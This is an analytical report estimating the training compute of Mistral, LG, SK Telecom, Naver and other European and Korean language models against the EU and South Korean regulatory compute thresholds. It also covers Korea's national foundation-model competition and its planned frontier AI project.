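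Mistral also trained the model further after the preview. When it released the weights later in October, it credited much of the improvement to three more weeks of reinforcement learning and said it saw "no signs of saturation". Running all 3,800 chips for three weeks at 5 to 20 percent utilisation, the range Denain and Wu assume for this kind of training, would add between 9 × 10^23 and 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP (bounded by assumption). The true addition was probably smaller, because Mistral was serving the preview to users from the same infrastructure, but even a small addition matters when the model is so close to the threshold.

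Large 4's training compute was below the South Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even if every chip had run at its peak 8-bit speed for 60 days, which no real training run achieves, the total would have been 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Whether newer models can fall below a line that an older one crossed

Mistral Large 2 was probably above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its newer replacement, Large 3, is probably below it because it uses a third as many parameters for each token. If a developer can improve its models and fall below the threshold at the same time, the threshold applies to the wrong models.

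The arithmetic supports this objection. Epoch AI's estimate for Large 2 implies that it was trained on 28 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, training would have taken 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Large 3 and 8.4 × 10^24 for Large 4, both below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Both figures are bounds that rest on assumptions. Large 2's compute doesn't count toward either total, because Mistral trained both later models from scratch.

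| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Estimated compute (bounded by assumption) | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2, July 2024 | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion | 1.15 to 2.1 × 10^25 | Over |
| Large 3, December 2025 | 41 billion | 41 trillion | 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Under |
| Medium 3.5, 2026 | 128 billion if dense | 13 trillion if dense | 5.5 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25 | Unknown |
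| Large 4, October 2026 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 1 to 2.5 × 10^25 | Over |

Large 4 weakens the objection, though. A developer with more hardware can make up for a lower active parameter count by training on more tokens. The active count rose by only a fifth between Large 3 and Large 4, while the combined peak speed of Mistral's training chips more than tripled. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that even larger models were coming. If the estimates are right, Mistral's flagship fell below the threshold for one generation and then rose above it again.

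The objection may hold for longer for other developers. A company that cannot buy thousands of new chips can still adopt a mixture-of-experts design, which may keep its training compute below 10^25 FLOP while its models improve. The Commission could then classify those models as posing systemic risk only by designating them one at a time.

### How Mistral classifies its models

On its legal website, Mistral classifies the base and instruction-tuned versions of Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", without adding "with systemic risk". This label does not strictly exclude the stricter category, since a systemic-risk model is legally also a general-purpose one, but a developer that had notified the Commission would be unlikely to omit those words. Mistral evidently regards Large 3 as subject only to the basic duties, which agrees with the estimate.

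The classification matters more than usual for Large 3 because Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, and would lose the open-source exemptions if the model posed systemic risk.

The evidence on Medium 3.5 is second-hand. ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' legal documents, reads the model card as classifying Medium 3.5 as a general-purpose AI model. That classification would hold whether the model was trained with more or less than 10^25 FLOP, so it doesn't show whether the presumption of systemic risk applies.

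Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The signature does not show whether any Mistral model counts as a systemic-risk model, because a company can sign the whole code before it has one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models, while the copyright duties apply much more widely.

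The training summaries that the AI Act requires don't help either. The official template has three brackets for the amount of text, and the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Mistral ticked it even for Ministral 3 3B, a three-billion-parameter model. The bracket is too wide to show whether Large 2, Large 3 and Large 4 cross the EU line, because all three would be under it at 10 trillion tokens and over it at 45 trillion. Developers may give a more exact figure but do not have to. For its assessment *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 80 of these summaries and criticised many of them as vague or incomplete.

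Mistral's launch of Large 4 looks more like the launch of a systemic-risk model. The company held back the weights for about three weeks while cybersecurity specialists, selected partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. Developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them for cybersecurity risks. But other companies run such tests voluntarily, and Mistral also had a commercial reason, since it is selling Large 4 as a tool for cyber defense.

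### What is known about the legal status

Whether a Mistral model falls into the EU category depends on the compute Mistral actually used, what it told the Commission, and how the Commission responded. An outside estimate or a label on Mistral's website does not settle the question. Almost none of the information that would settle it is public. The Commission's list of systemic-risk models, which Article 52 requires, does not appear to be available as of early December 2026, and no public decision seems to designate a Mistral model or accept that one poses no systemic risk. This absence is weak evidence in either direction, because notifications are confidential until the Commission chooses to publish something.

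The legal consequences of exceeding the compute threshold depend on a model's release date. Large 2 was on the market before August 2025, so even if it is a systemic-risk model, Mistral has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Large 3 came out after the rules began to apply, so Mistral had to meet whichever duties applied at its level of compute from the first day. Mistral has since deprecated Large 3 and now directs new users to Large 4 (Mistral, 2025), but anyone who downloaded the Large 3 weights can keep using them.

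Large 4 is the first Mistral flagship released since the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and it has no transition period. If Mistral expected the run to exceed 10^25 FLOP, its notification would have been due in the summer, given a run of about two months before a launch in early October. If Mistral expected to stay just below that threshold and crossed it only through later reinforcement learning, the deadline would have been later. Mistral can quickly work out whether the model exceeded the threshold from its chip logs and token count, while outsiders can only estimate a range for the compute used.

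Mistral could also have notified the Commission and argued, with some evidence, that Large 4 poses no systemic risk. In blind code comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 78 percent of cases, and by November Opus 5.5 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model. A compute total of only one to two times the threshold would also support this argument.

Mistral's marketing would make the argument harder. At the launch, Mistral called Large 4 one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity and placed it among the top five on an independent index. Cyberattacks are among the large-scale harms that the systemic-risk rules are meant to prevent. On one of the index's tests, in which a model reproduces a real software flaw and then patches it, Large 4 scored 82 percent, higher than any other model. Part of that lead comes from several closed models refusing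 the task and scoring close to zero, so it is weaker evidence of relative skill than it seems. Still, Mistral would struggle to tell the regulator that Large 4 is well behind the most advanced models while telling customers that it is one of the strongest for cybersecurity. Large 4's high refusal rate on malicious requests would not help either, since the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for exemption.

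### Other EU developers

Among models with public sizes and token counts, none from another EU developer comes close to the threshold. Aleph Alpha, a German company that was once Mistral's main European rival, trained the seven-billion-parameter Pharia-1-LLM-7B (2024) on 7.7 trillion tokens, which took 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP (calculated), about 3 percent of the threshold. EuroLLM-22B, which a group of universities and companies built with EU funding, has 22 billion parameters and used about four trillion tokens, for 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP (calculated). The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's ALIA-40B, funded by the Spanish government, has 40 billion parameters and used about 9.4 trillion tokens, for 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated), a little under a quarter of the threshold. Apertus, built by public institutions in Switzerland, outside the EU, is the publicly funded European model nearest to the threshold.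 Its dense version has 70 billion parameters and used 15 trillion tokens, for 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated). All four models are above 10^23 FLOP, so the basic duties apply to any of them on the EU market, subject to the open-source exemptions.

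## South Korea's national foundation-model project

Most of South Korea's leading large models of 2026 come from a government competition. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which also enforces the AI Basic Act, launched it in June 2025. The competition's best-documented entry, SK Telecom's A.X K1, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a quarter of the EU threshold and a fortieth of the Korean one. The other entries examined here probably stayed below the EU threshold too. A much larger state project, due to start in 2027, would have enough chips to cross the Korean threshold, although its stated goal may not require that much compute.

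### How the competition works

The ministry chose five teams in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft. The state gives the teams chips and data, evaluates their models about every six months and drops the weakest team until two remain. It plans to support those two until the end of 2027.

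The project's target is at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The comparison is with models from the previous six months, so the target rises as foreign developers improve (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, ZDNet Korea). The teams also have to train their models from scratch, and Naver lost its place because of this rule. The rule makes compute easier to estimate because there is no other developer's training to include.

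For most of the teams, the main benefit is the chips the state rents for them. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, puts the support at around 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. These figures are evidently per team. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, reports for the news site iNews24 that the ministry expects six months' rent to cost about 40 billion won per team. That works out at roughly 9,100 won, or just under seven US dollars, per chip per hour if each team has 1,000 chips, but about 20 dollars, which is implausibly high, if three teams share them.

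The evaluations award up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user ratings. In the second round, 25 of the benchmark points came from an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and 15 came from a South Korean public agency. A panel of 185 members of the public decided ten of the user points. Teams get no points directly for model size or compute, so a longer training run helps only if it makes the model noticeably better by the next deadline.

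### The results so far

The ministry removed Naver Cloud and NC AI after the first evaluation in January 2026. This was one more company than it had planned to remove, so in February it admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up, after another selection process.

Scores in the second evaluation, in August, were close. The four teams averaged 22.5 points on benchmarks, 28.8 from experts and 17.6 from users. The gaps between the best and worst teams were 4, 2.4 and 5 points respectively, and a different team came first in each part. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. Motif was eliminated, although its model, Motif 3, had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which the ministry said was the tenth-best score in the world and the best outside the United States and China. The ministry attributed the decision to Motif's weaker marks for usability and practical application, and dismissed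 the company's objection in September.

Some critics had suspected developers of tuning their models to the published tests. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it found no sign of systematic memorisation, and the ministry did not consider the matter in its scoring.

The competition has no winners yet. The third round is scheduled to run until the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to pick the two finalists in mid-February. It originally meant to pick them by the end of 2026, and some press reports in October still gave that date.

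### SK Telecom's published compute budget

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives both a compute budget and the inputs behind it, which few developers do. The company had about 75 days for pre-training and 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips. It assumed that each chip would sustain 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

1,024 × 3.84 × 10^14 × 75 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.55 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure was disclosed, but SK Telecom calculated it in advance to decide the model's size and how many tokens to train it on. The speed is an estimate based on DeepSeek's published results, about 39 percent of the H200's 16-bit peak. It may be slightly optimistic, since DeepSeek's V3 run works out at about 3.4 × 10^14.

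The design method gives a somewhat lower total. A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token, and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^12 ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The 10 trillion figure is rounded. SK Telecom trained the model on 7 trillion tokens of general material, 1.66 trillion of more difficult material and 600 billion in a final stage on handling long texts. The total of 9.26 trillion tokens lowers the compute to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated), 28 percent below the budget. The chips probably ran more slowly than SK Telecom had assumed, or were interrupted.

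SK Telecom increased the number of chips to 1,536 during training, so the original budget is not a strict maximum. If all 1,536 had run for the full 75 days at the planned speed, they would have performed 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP (bounded by assumption). The token count suggests the true figure was well below this and that the extra chips mainly helped SK Telecom finish on time.

Counting the compute used to produce synthetic data would not raise the total much. SK Telecom obtained trillions of tokens by using language models to rephrase Korean web pages and to write explanations and worked reasoning, and a separate model to extract text from PDF files. If a model with 70 billion active parameters had written three trillion of these tokens, that would add 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the budgeted total to about 3.0 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU threshold. This assumption is generous, because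 SK Telecom used a lightweight model for some of the work.

A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters, so SK Telecom would have had to train it on about 50 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 505 trillion to reach 10^26. The company didn't have enough data or time to do either. It developed the model in about four months to meet the competition's schedule, and chose the model's size to fit the compute it could use in that period.

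### A.X K2 used less compute than its predecessor

SK Telecom entered a new model, A.X K2, in the second round. Its model card, SKT's *A.X-K2*, gives 688 billion parameters in total, a third more than A.X K1, but the same 33 billion active parameters. SK Telecom again trained from scratch, this time on about 8.2 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 × 10^9 × 8.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated)

So the larger model took less compute than the smaller one, and it performs much better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, A.X K1 scored 8.3 percent and A.X K2 scored 27.8 percent. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they scored 1 percent and 45.8 percent. These are SK Telecom's own comparisons, but the gap is too wide for the choice of test conditions to explain. Better data and more effective post-training probably explain much of it.

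Post-training added little to the compute total. SK Telecom fine-tuned the model on about 60.6 billion tokens of example answers, which took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP (calculated), less than 1 percent of the pre-training compute. The reinforcement learning that followed used roughly 100,000 prompts. If the model generated 100 answers of 20,000 tokens each per prompt, the total would be 200 billion tokens. That would take 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP (bounded by assumption), or 4 percent of the pre-training compute, at the higher rate used earlier for this kind of training, ten FLOP per active parameter per token.

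The company could have trained for longer. It started with a pool of about 16.2 trillion tokens and filtered out half of it for quality. Training once on the whole pool would have taken 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still only a third of the EU threshold. Chips were probably not the main limit either. At an assumed 9 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, which is 40 percent of the B200's 16-bit peak, the 768 chips the state provided to each team could have completed the A.X K2 pre-training run in 27 days. The round lasted about six months, and the remaining time would have gone to data preparation, experiments, post-training and tests.

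### Upstage, NC AI and Motif

Upstage's first-round model, Solar Open, has 102 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. Upstage trained it on 19.7 trillion tokens, twice as many as SK Telecom used, but training took only 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated) because so few of the parameters are active.

NC AI's model, VAETKI, has 112 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active. Training it on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Qwen3, would have taken 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This figure is an assumed upper bound, because NC AI had only a few months for its first large model and probably used far fewer tokens.

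For the second-round models from Upstage and Motif, Solar Open 2 and Motif 3, the state's chips provide an upper bound. At the speed assumed above, 768 B200s perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day:

768 × 9 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP

Those chips would therefore need about 170 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than four and a half years to reach the Korean threshold of 10^26. Motif joined the competition on 20 February 2026, and the ministry announced the results 179 days later, on 18 August. Even if Motif had started pre-training the day it joined and used every chip without a break, it would not have reached 10^25 FLOP on those chips alone until early August, leaving about nine days for post-training and the evaluation.

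A pre-training run of 120 days is a more realistic maximum for either company, and would give 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP (bounded by assumption). The total could be higher if Upstage or Motif had other chips or used 8-bit arithmetic to train faster. But the totals are probably well below this bound, because SK Telecom needed less than a quarter as much compute for A.X K2. To cross the EU threshold on 36 trillion tokens, Solar Open 2 would have needed 46 billion active parameters instead of 12 billion.

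| Model | Active and total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of Korean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 33 of 519 billion | 9.26 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 (disclosed budget); 1.8 × 10^24 (calculated) | 18 to 25% | 1.8 to 2.5% |
| A.X K2 | 33 of 688 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 (calculated) | 16% | 1.6% |
| Solar Open | 12 of 102 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 (calculated) | 14% | 1.4% |
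| VAETKI | 10 of 112 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | At most 2.2 × 10^24 (bounded by assumption) | At most 22% | At most 2.2% |
| Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 | Not used | Not used | At most 7.2 × 10^24 (bounded by assumption) | At most 72% | At most 7% |

Almost no error in the inputs would change the result for the Korean models. The calculated figures for A.X K2 and Solar Open would stay below 10^26 FLOP even if they were too low by a factor of 31, the widest error Epoch AI's grades allow for. The EU threshold is closer, but A.X K2 would cross it only if its estimate of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP were too low by a factor of six.

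### What a run of 10^26 FLOP would need

No team in the competition gets enough chips for long enough to train a model that meets the Korean compute condition. The table below assumes that each chip performs 9 × 10^14 FLOP per second and that a single training run uses all of a team's chips without interruption.

| Chips | Who would have them | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
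| 768 | Each team in the first half of 2026 | 167 | 1,675 |
| 1,000 | Each team in the third round, and each finalist in 2027 | 129 | 1,286 |
| 3,000 | The three remaining teams, if they pooled their chips | 43 | 429 |
| 10,000 | The planned frontier AI project | 13 | 129 |
| 15,000 | The National AI Computing Center, as planned for 2028 | 9 | 86 |

A finalist with 1,000 chips could cross the EU threshold in 2027 if it spent more than four months on one training run. Over the whole year, the same chips could perform at most 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the Korean threshold.

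The difficulty with a run of 10^26 FLOP is getting thousands of chips into one place and letting one developer use them for months, rather than the rent. Such a run takes about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost about 280 billion won (210 million dollars) at the price the ministry expects to pay in the third round. That is seven times the rent for one team's chips in that round, but only 6 percent of what the government wants to invest in its next project.

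A developer would also need a model large enough to use that much compute. If trained on 36 trillion tokens, it would need 463 billion active parameters, 14 times as many as A.X K2 has. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would be a big step up for any of the teams, but pre-training it would take only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the Korean threshold. Reinforcement learning would have to supply most of the remaining compute.

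### The frontier AI project

The government has concluded that the competition is too small for its original purpose. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and the ministry spent the next two months asking companies and experts whether to change course. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said afterwards that South Korea could not keep up with frontier models by giving teams 1,000 chips each (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The companies advised the ministry to concentrate its resources.

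The result is a separate "frontier AI" project. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won and wants private investors to match it. The government would take shares in return, possibly in a new company. Most of the state's money, 3.85 trillion won, is for 10,000 chips from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, the one after the B200's, and another 800 billion won is for data. According to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the data money would buy about one trillion tokens of high-quality text, which is useful for improving a model but a small part of what a 10^26 FLOP training run would consume.

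The competition's two finalists may apply to join the frontier project or concentrate on adapting their models for industry. Other companies may also apply to join. Some experts doubt that the country needs both programs. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

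The project's funding has cleared its main political hurdle, though it may have been cut. The project depends on a new Future Response Fund, which can buy shares as well as give grants. According to 박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, the National Assembly approved the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 and created the fund, but cut the fund's planned spending by 6.4 trillion won. The fund also pays for other things, so the cut may not have affected AI. A day after the vote, 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, still put government spending on AI at 9.4 trillion won, the amount the ministry had proposed for itself in September. That total would have been much lower if the frontier project had lost most of its funding.

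### Whether a Korean model could cross the line in 2027 or 2028

The frontier project's 10,000 chips would take 129 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at the speed assumed for the B200. The new chips should be faster, and if they sustain twice that speed, the run would take 64 days. Private investors could shorten it further by paying for more chips.

A training run could cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold in 2027 only if almost everything went to plan. The ministry hopes to choose the companies in February and begin in March. All 10,000 chips would then have to be working by 24 August at the slower speed, or by 28 October at the faster one. Before that, the developer would have to take delivery of a new generation of chips that companies around the world also want, install them, and settle the design of a model many times larger than any it had trained before. Testing that design in smaller runs first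 would be safer, but would push the main run into 2028.

In 2028, chip supply would be less of a problem, and how the developer used the chips would matter more. Over a full year, 10,000 chips at the slower speed could perform 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a single model would need 35 percent of their capacity to cross the Korean threshold. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's computing and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. With those shares, a final run would reach only 2.7 × 10^25 or 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP (bounded by assumption), above the EU threshold but below the Korean one. At the faster speed, one model would need only 18 percent of the capacity to cross the Korean threshold, which is between the two estimated shares.

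The shares from OpenAI and MiniMax may be too low for this case, partly because they measure spending rather than FLOP. A company set up to build one national model would also have fewer products to divide its chips among. But the government may want several companies to share the chips, as it has throughout the competition, and any model the public uses will need chips for inference. The government has budgeted for about 2,000 rented B200s for a separate chatbot service, as many as it has promised the two finalists combined.

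The project's own goal is the strongest reason to expect its models to stay below the Korean threshold. Ryu considers it unrealistic to match the big American companies and is aiming for a level close to China's best open models. Chinese developers have reached that level with relatively little compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a leading Chinese open model of 2025 with 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated). Newer Chinese models may have needed much more, but even ten times as much would be under a third of the threshold. If a Korean developer can reach its goal with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it has little reason to use more than three times as much compute on the same model.

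Other data centers could provide the compute later in the decade. Under plans from 2025, the National AI Computing Center, a public-private facility in the southwestern county of Haenam, is to have 15,000 advanced chips by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. SK Group and Amazon are building a center in Ulsan that they expect to hold about 60,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in three weeks. Nvidia has also agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. By 2028, the country will probably have several times the chips needed for a run of this size. But they will belong to different owners, who will use them for many purposes, from designing cars to serving cloud customers, and so far only the frontier project sets aside 10,000 for a single effort.

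A South Korean model could therefore cross 10^26 FLOP in 2028, but this would take a deliberate decision. The government would have to keep most of the 10,000 chips together for one developer, the chips would have to arrive by about the end of 2027, and the developer would have to choose a design with far more active parameters than South Korean companies have used so far. If the government splits the chips among several teams, or the developer copies the sparse designs that now dominate Chinese open models, the resulting models will probably stay below the threshold.

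The same chips would reach the EU threshold in 13 days. So if a developer offers a model from the frontier project in the EU, the model could be presumed to pose systemic risk there while remaining outside the frontier duties in South Korea.

Even if the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the developer could dispute the other two Korean conditions. It could argue that its technology was not the most advanced, since it had openly aimed only to come close to the best Chinese models. The condition about harm would be harder to dispute. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon has justified the project partly by the need to respond to cybersecurity threats, and a model that can find and fix software flaws can usually help attackers too. The ministry would also be in an awkward position, because it would be overseeing the safety duties of a company in which the state had invested trillions of won and whose success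 it had promised to the public.

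## LG's EXAONE and Naver's HyperCLOVA X

In January 2026 LG AI Research won the first round of South Korea's national competition and the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud. LG also publishes more about its models than Naver does. It has reported the training compute of several models. The highest figure, 2.69 × 10^24 FLOP, is about a quarter of the EU threshold and less than 3 percent of the Korean one. Naver seldom gives both a model's size and its token count, so outsiders can only put bounds on its compute. Even on high estimates, the Naver models examined here stay below 10^25 FLOP, though two come close.

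### LG's disclosed figures

LG's technical report *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) gives both inputs for the design formula and the result. The larger of the two models it describes is dense, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 14 × 10^12 ≈ 2.69 × 10^24 FLOP (disclosed)

LG's stated total matches the formula to three digits. The small version has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. LG states 8.65 × 10^22 FLOP for it, almost the same as the formula's 8.64 × 10^22. LG therefore almost certainly calculated these figures from the formula rather than measuring them on its chips. The figures cover only pre-training.

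The previous model, EXAONE 3.5, also had a 32-billion-parameter version, which LG trained on 6.5 trillion tokens using 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated). LG more than doubled the compute between the two versions by adding only data, mainly to give the newer model more general knowledge.

For the national competition LG switched to a mixture-of-experts design. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 236 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active, trained on 11 trillion tokens:

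6 × 23 × 10^9 × 11 × 10^12 ≈ 1.52 × 10^24 FLOP (disclosed)

The available hardware makes this figure plausible. In the first round, the government rented chips equivalent to about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100s and divided them among LG, Upstage and NC AI, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). If LG received a third of them and each chip sustained the speed SK Telecom had planned for its own, pre-training would have taken about 46 days, within the roughly five months LG had between its selection and the first evaluation.

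### Why a model seven times larger took less compute

K-EXAONE has more than seven times as many parameters as EXAONE 4.0 but took 43 percent less compute to train, mostly because it uses fewer parameters for each token. Its router sends each token to eight of 128 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* explains that only about a tenth of the parameters are in use at a time. Training therefore required 1.38 × 10^11 FLOP per token, compared with 1.92 × 10^11 for EXAONE 4.0, a reduction of 28 percent. LG also trained K-EXAONE on 21 percent fewer tokens.

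For K-EXAONE, LG redesigned the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and enlarged its vocabulary from about 100,000 entries to 150,000. Some of the new entries are whole phrases, so "New York" can be one token instead of two. Each token now holds about 30 percent more text on average. At that rate, K-EXAONE's 11 trillion training tokens contain about as much text as the 14 trillion old ones LG used for EXAONE 4.0. A developer can therefore lower its training compute without training on less text, by cutting the text into larger pieces.

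Using K-EXAONE's total parameter count in the formula would give 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

LG's figure leaves out some compute that the European Commission would count. LG extended the model's context length in two further stages, fine-tuned it and applied reinforcement learning. It also generated synthetic text, including step-by-step reasoning based on real documents. Assuming that post-training added 20 percent to the pre-training total and that a model with 100 billion active parameters generated three trillion tokens of training text, the total would rise to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still only about a quarter of the EU threshold.

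### K-EXAONE 2.0 and the compute it inherited

LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026 for the second round. It has 750 billion parameters, and LG AI Research calls it the largest foundation model developed in South Korea. LG AI Research's model card, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, lists 37 billion active parameters but no token count.

LG "upcycled" K-EXAONE to make K-EXAONE 2.0, adding layers to the trained model, widening the existing ones and continuing training (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report*). Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the original model counts towards the new model's total. Korea's Article 32 refers to cumulative compute, which suggests the same rule. K-EXAONE 2.0 therefore starts at 1.52 × 10^24 FLOP, and each further trillion tokens adds 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

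SK Telecom's training run in the same round suggests how much compute LG could have added. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 512 B200 chips for about 70 days (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *A.X K2 Technical Report*). The model took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, well below the 9 × 10^14 assumed in the previous section for the competition's B200s. If LG used as much compute as SK Telecom in that round, K-EXAONE 2.0 reached about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If LG ran all 768 of its state-funded chips for 120 days, the total would be 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP at SK Telecom's speed and 8.7 × 10^24 at the speed assumed in the previous section.

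LG could have used more compute by adding its own chips or by training with 8-bit arithmetic, which it used for the first K-EXAONE. But reaching 10^25 FLOP in total would have required training the enlarged model on another 38 trillion tokens, more than three times what LG used for K-EXAONE. Reaching the Korean threshold would have required about 444 trillion additional tokens.

| LG model | Active and total parameters | Pre-training tokens | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of Korean threshold |
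|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 32 billion, dense | 6.5 trillion | 1.25 × 10^24 (calculated) | 12% | 1.2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion, dense | 14 trillion | 2.69 × 10^24 (disclosed) | 27% | 2.7% |
| K-EXAONE | 23 of 236 billion | 11 trillion | 1.52 × 10^24 (disclosed) | 15% | 1.5% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 37 of 750 billion | K-EXAONE's 11 trillion, plus 7 to 32 trillion (assumed) | 3.1 to 8.7 × 10^24 (bounded by assumption) | 31 to 87% | 3.1 to 8.7% |

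LG could also use its own results to argue that K-EXAONE 2.0 does not meet the second Korean condition, which concerns the most advanced technology. On its model card, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored below the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 21 of 24 tests. It scored higher on the other three, which were one test of finding information in long texts and both safety tests.

### Bounds for Naver's models

In May 2021 Naver, which runs South Korea's main search portal, announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 with 204 billion parameters. It also described an 82-billion-parameter version and a collection of about 560 billion tokens. Training the larger model once on the whole collection would have taken 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP (bounded by assumption), about 7 percent of the EU threshold.

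Its successor, HyperCLOVA X, came out in 2023. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (April 2024) distinguishes a large and a small version but does not appear to give the parameter or token count of either, so any estimate of training compute has to use guesses for both. A low estimate, assuming 82 billion parameters and two trillion tokens (as many as Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023), is 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A high estimate, assuming 204 billion parameters, all of them active, and 3.5 trillion tokens (as many as for Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of that year), is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

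This is the least certain of the Naver estimates. With 204 billion parameters, the model would cross the EU threshold at 8.2 trillion tokens, and Meta used almost twice that many for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Naver may have kept training later versions for longer than assumed here. The same model would need ten times as many tokens, 82 trillion, to reach the Korean threshold.

Naver disclosed more about HyperCLOVA X THINK, its first reasoning model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) gives the amount of pre-training data, roughly six trillion tokens, but not the number of parameters. Training on that much data would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 32 billion parameters and 7.3 × 10^24 for one with 204 billion. To reach 10^25 FLOP on the same data, THINK would need 278 billion active parameters, more than any model Naver is known to have announced. The report also describes the training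 compute as substantially lower than that of similar-sized models, which makes the top of the range unlikely.

The sizes of the SEED models are known because anyone can download their weights. Those that Naver released up to the summer of 2025 have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Training the largest on 36 trillion tokens, the number reported for Qwen3, would have taken 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Naver made that model by pruning, which means removing parameters from a larger model. Under the Commission's approach, the compute used to train the larger model would presumably count too, so the smaller model's total for legal purposes would be at least as high as the larger model's.

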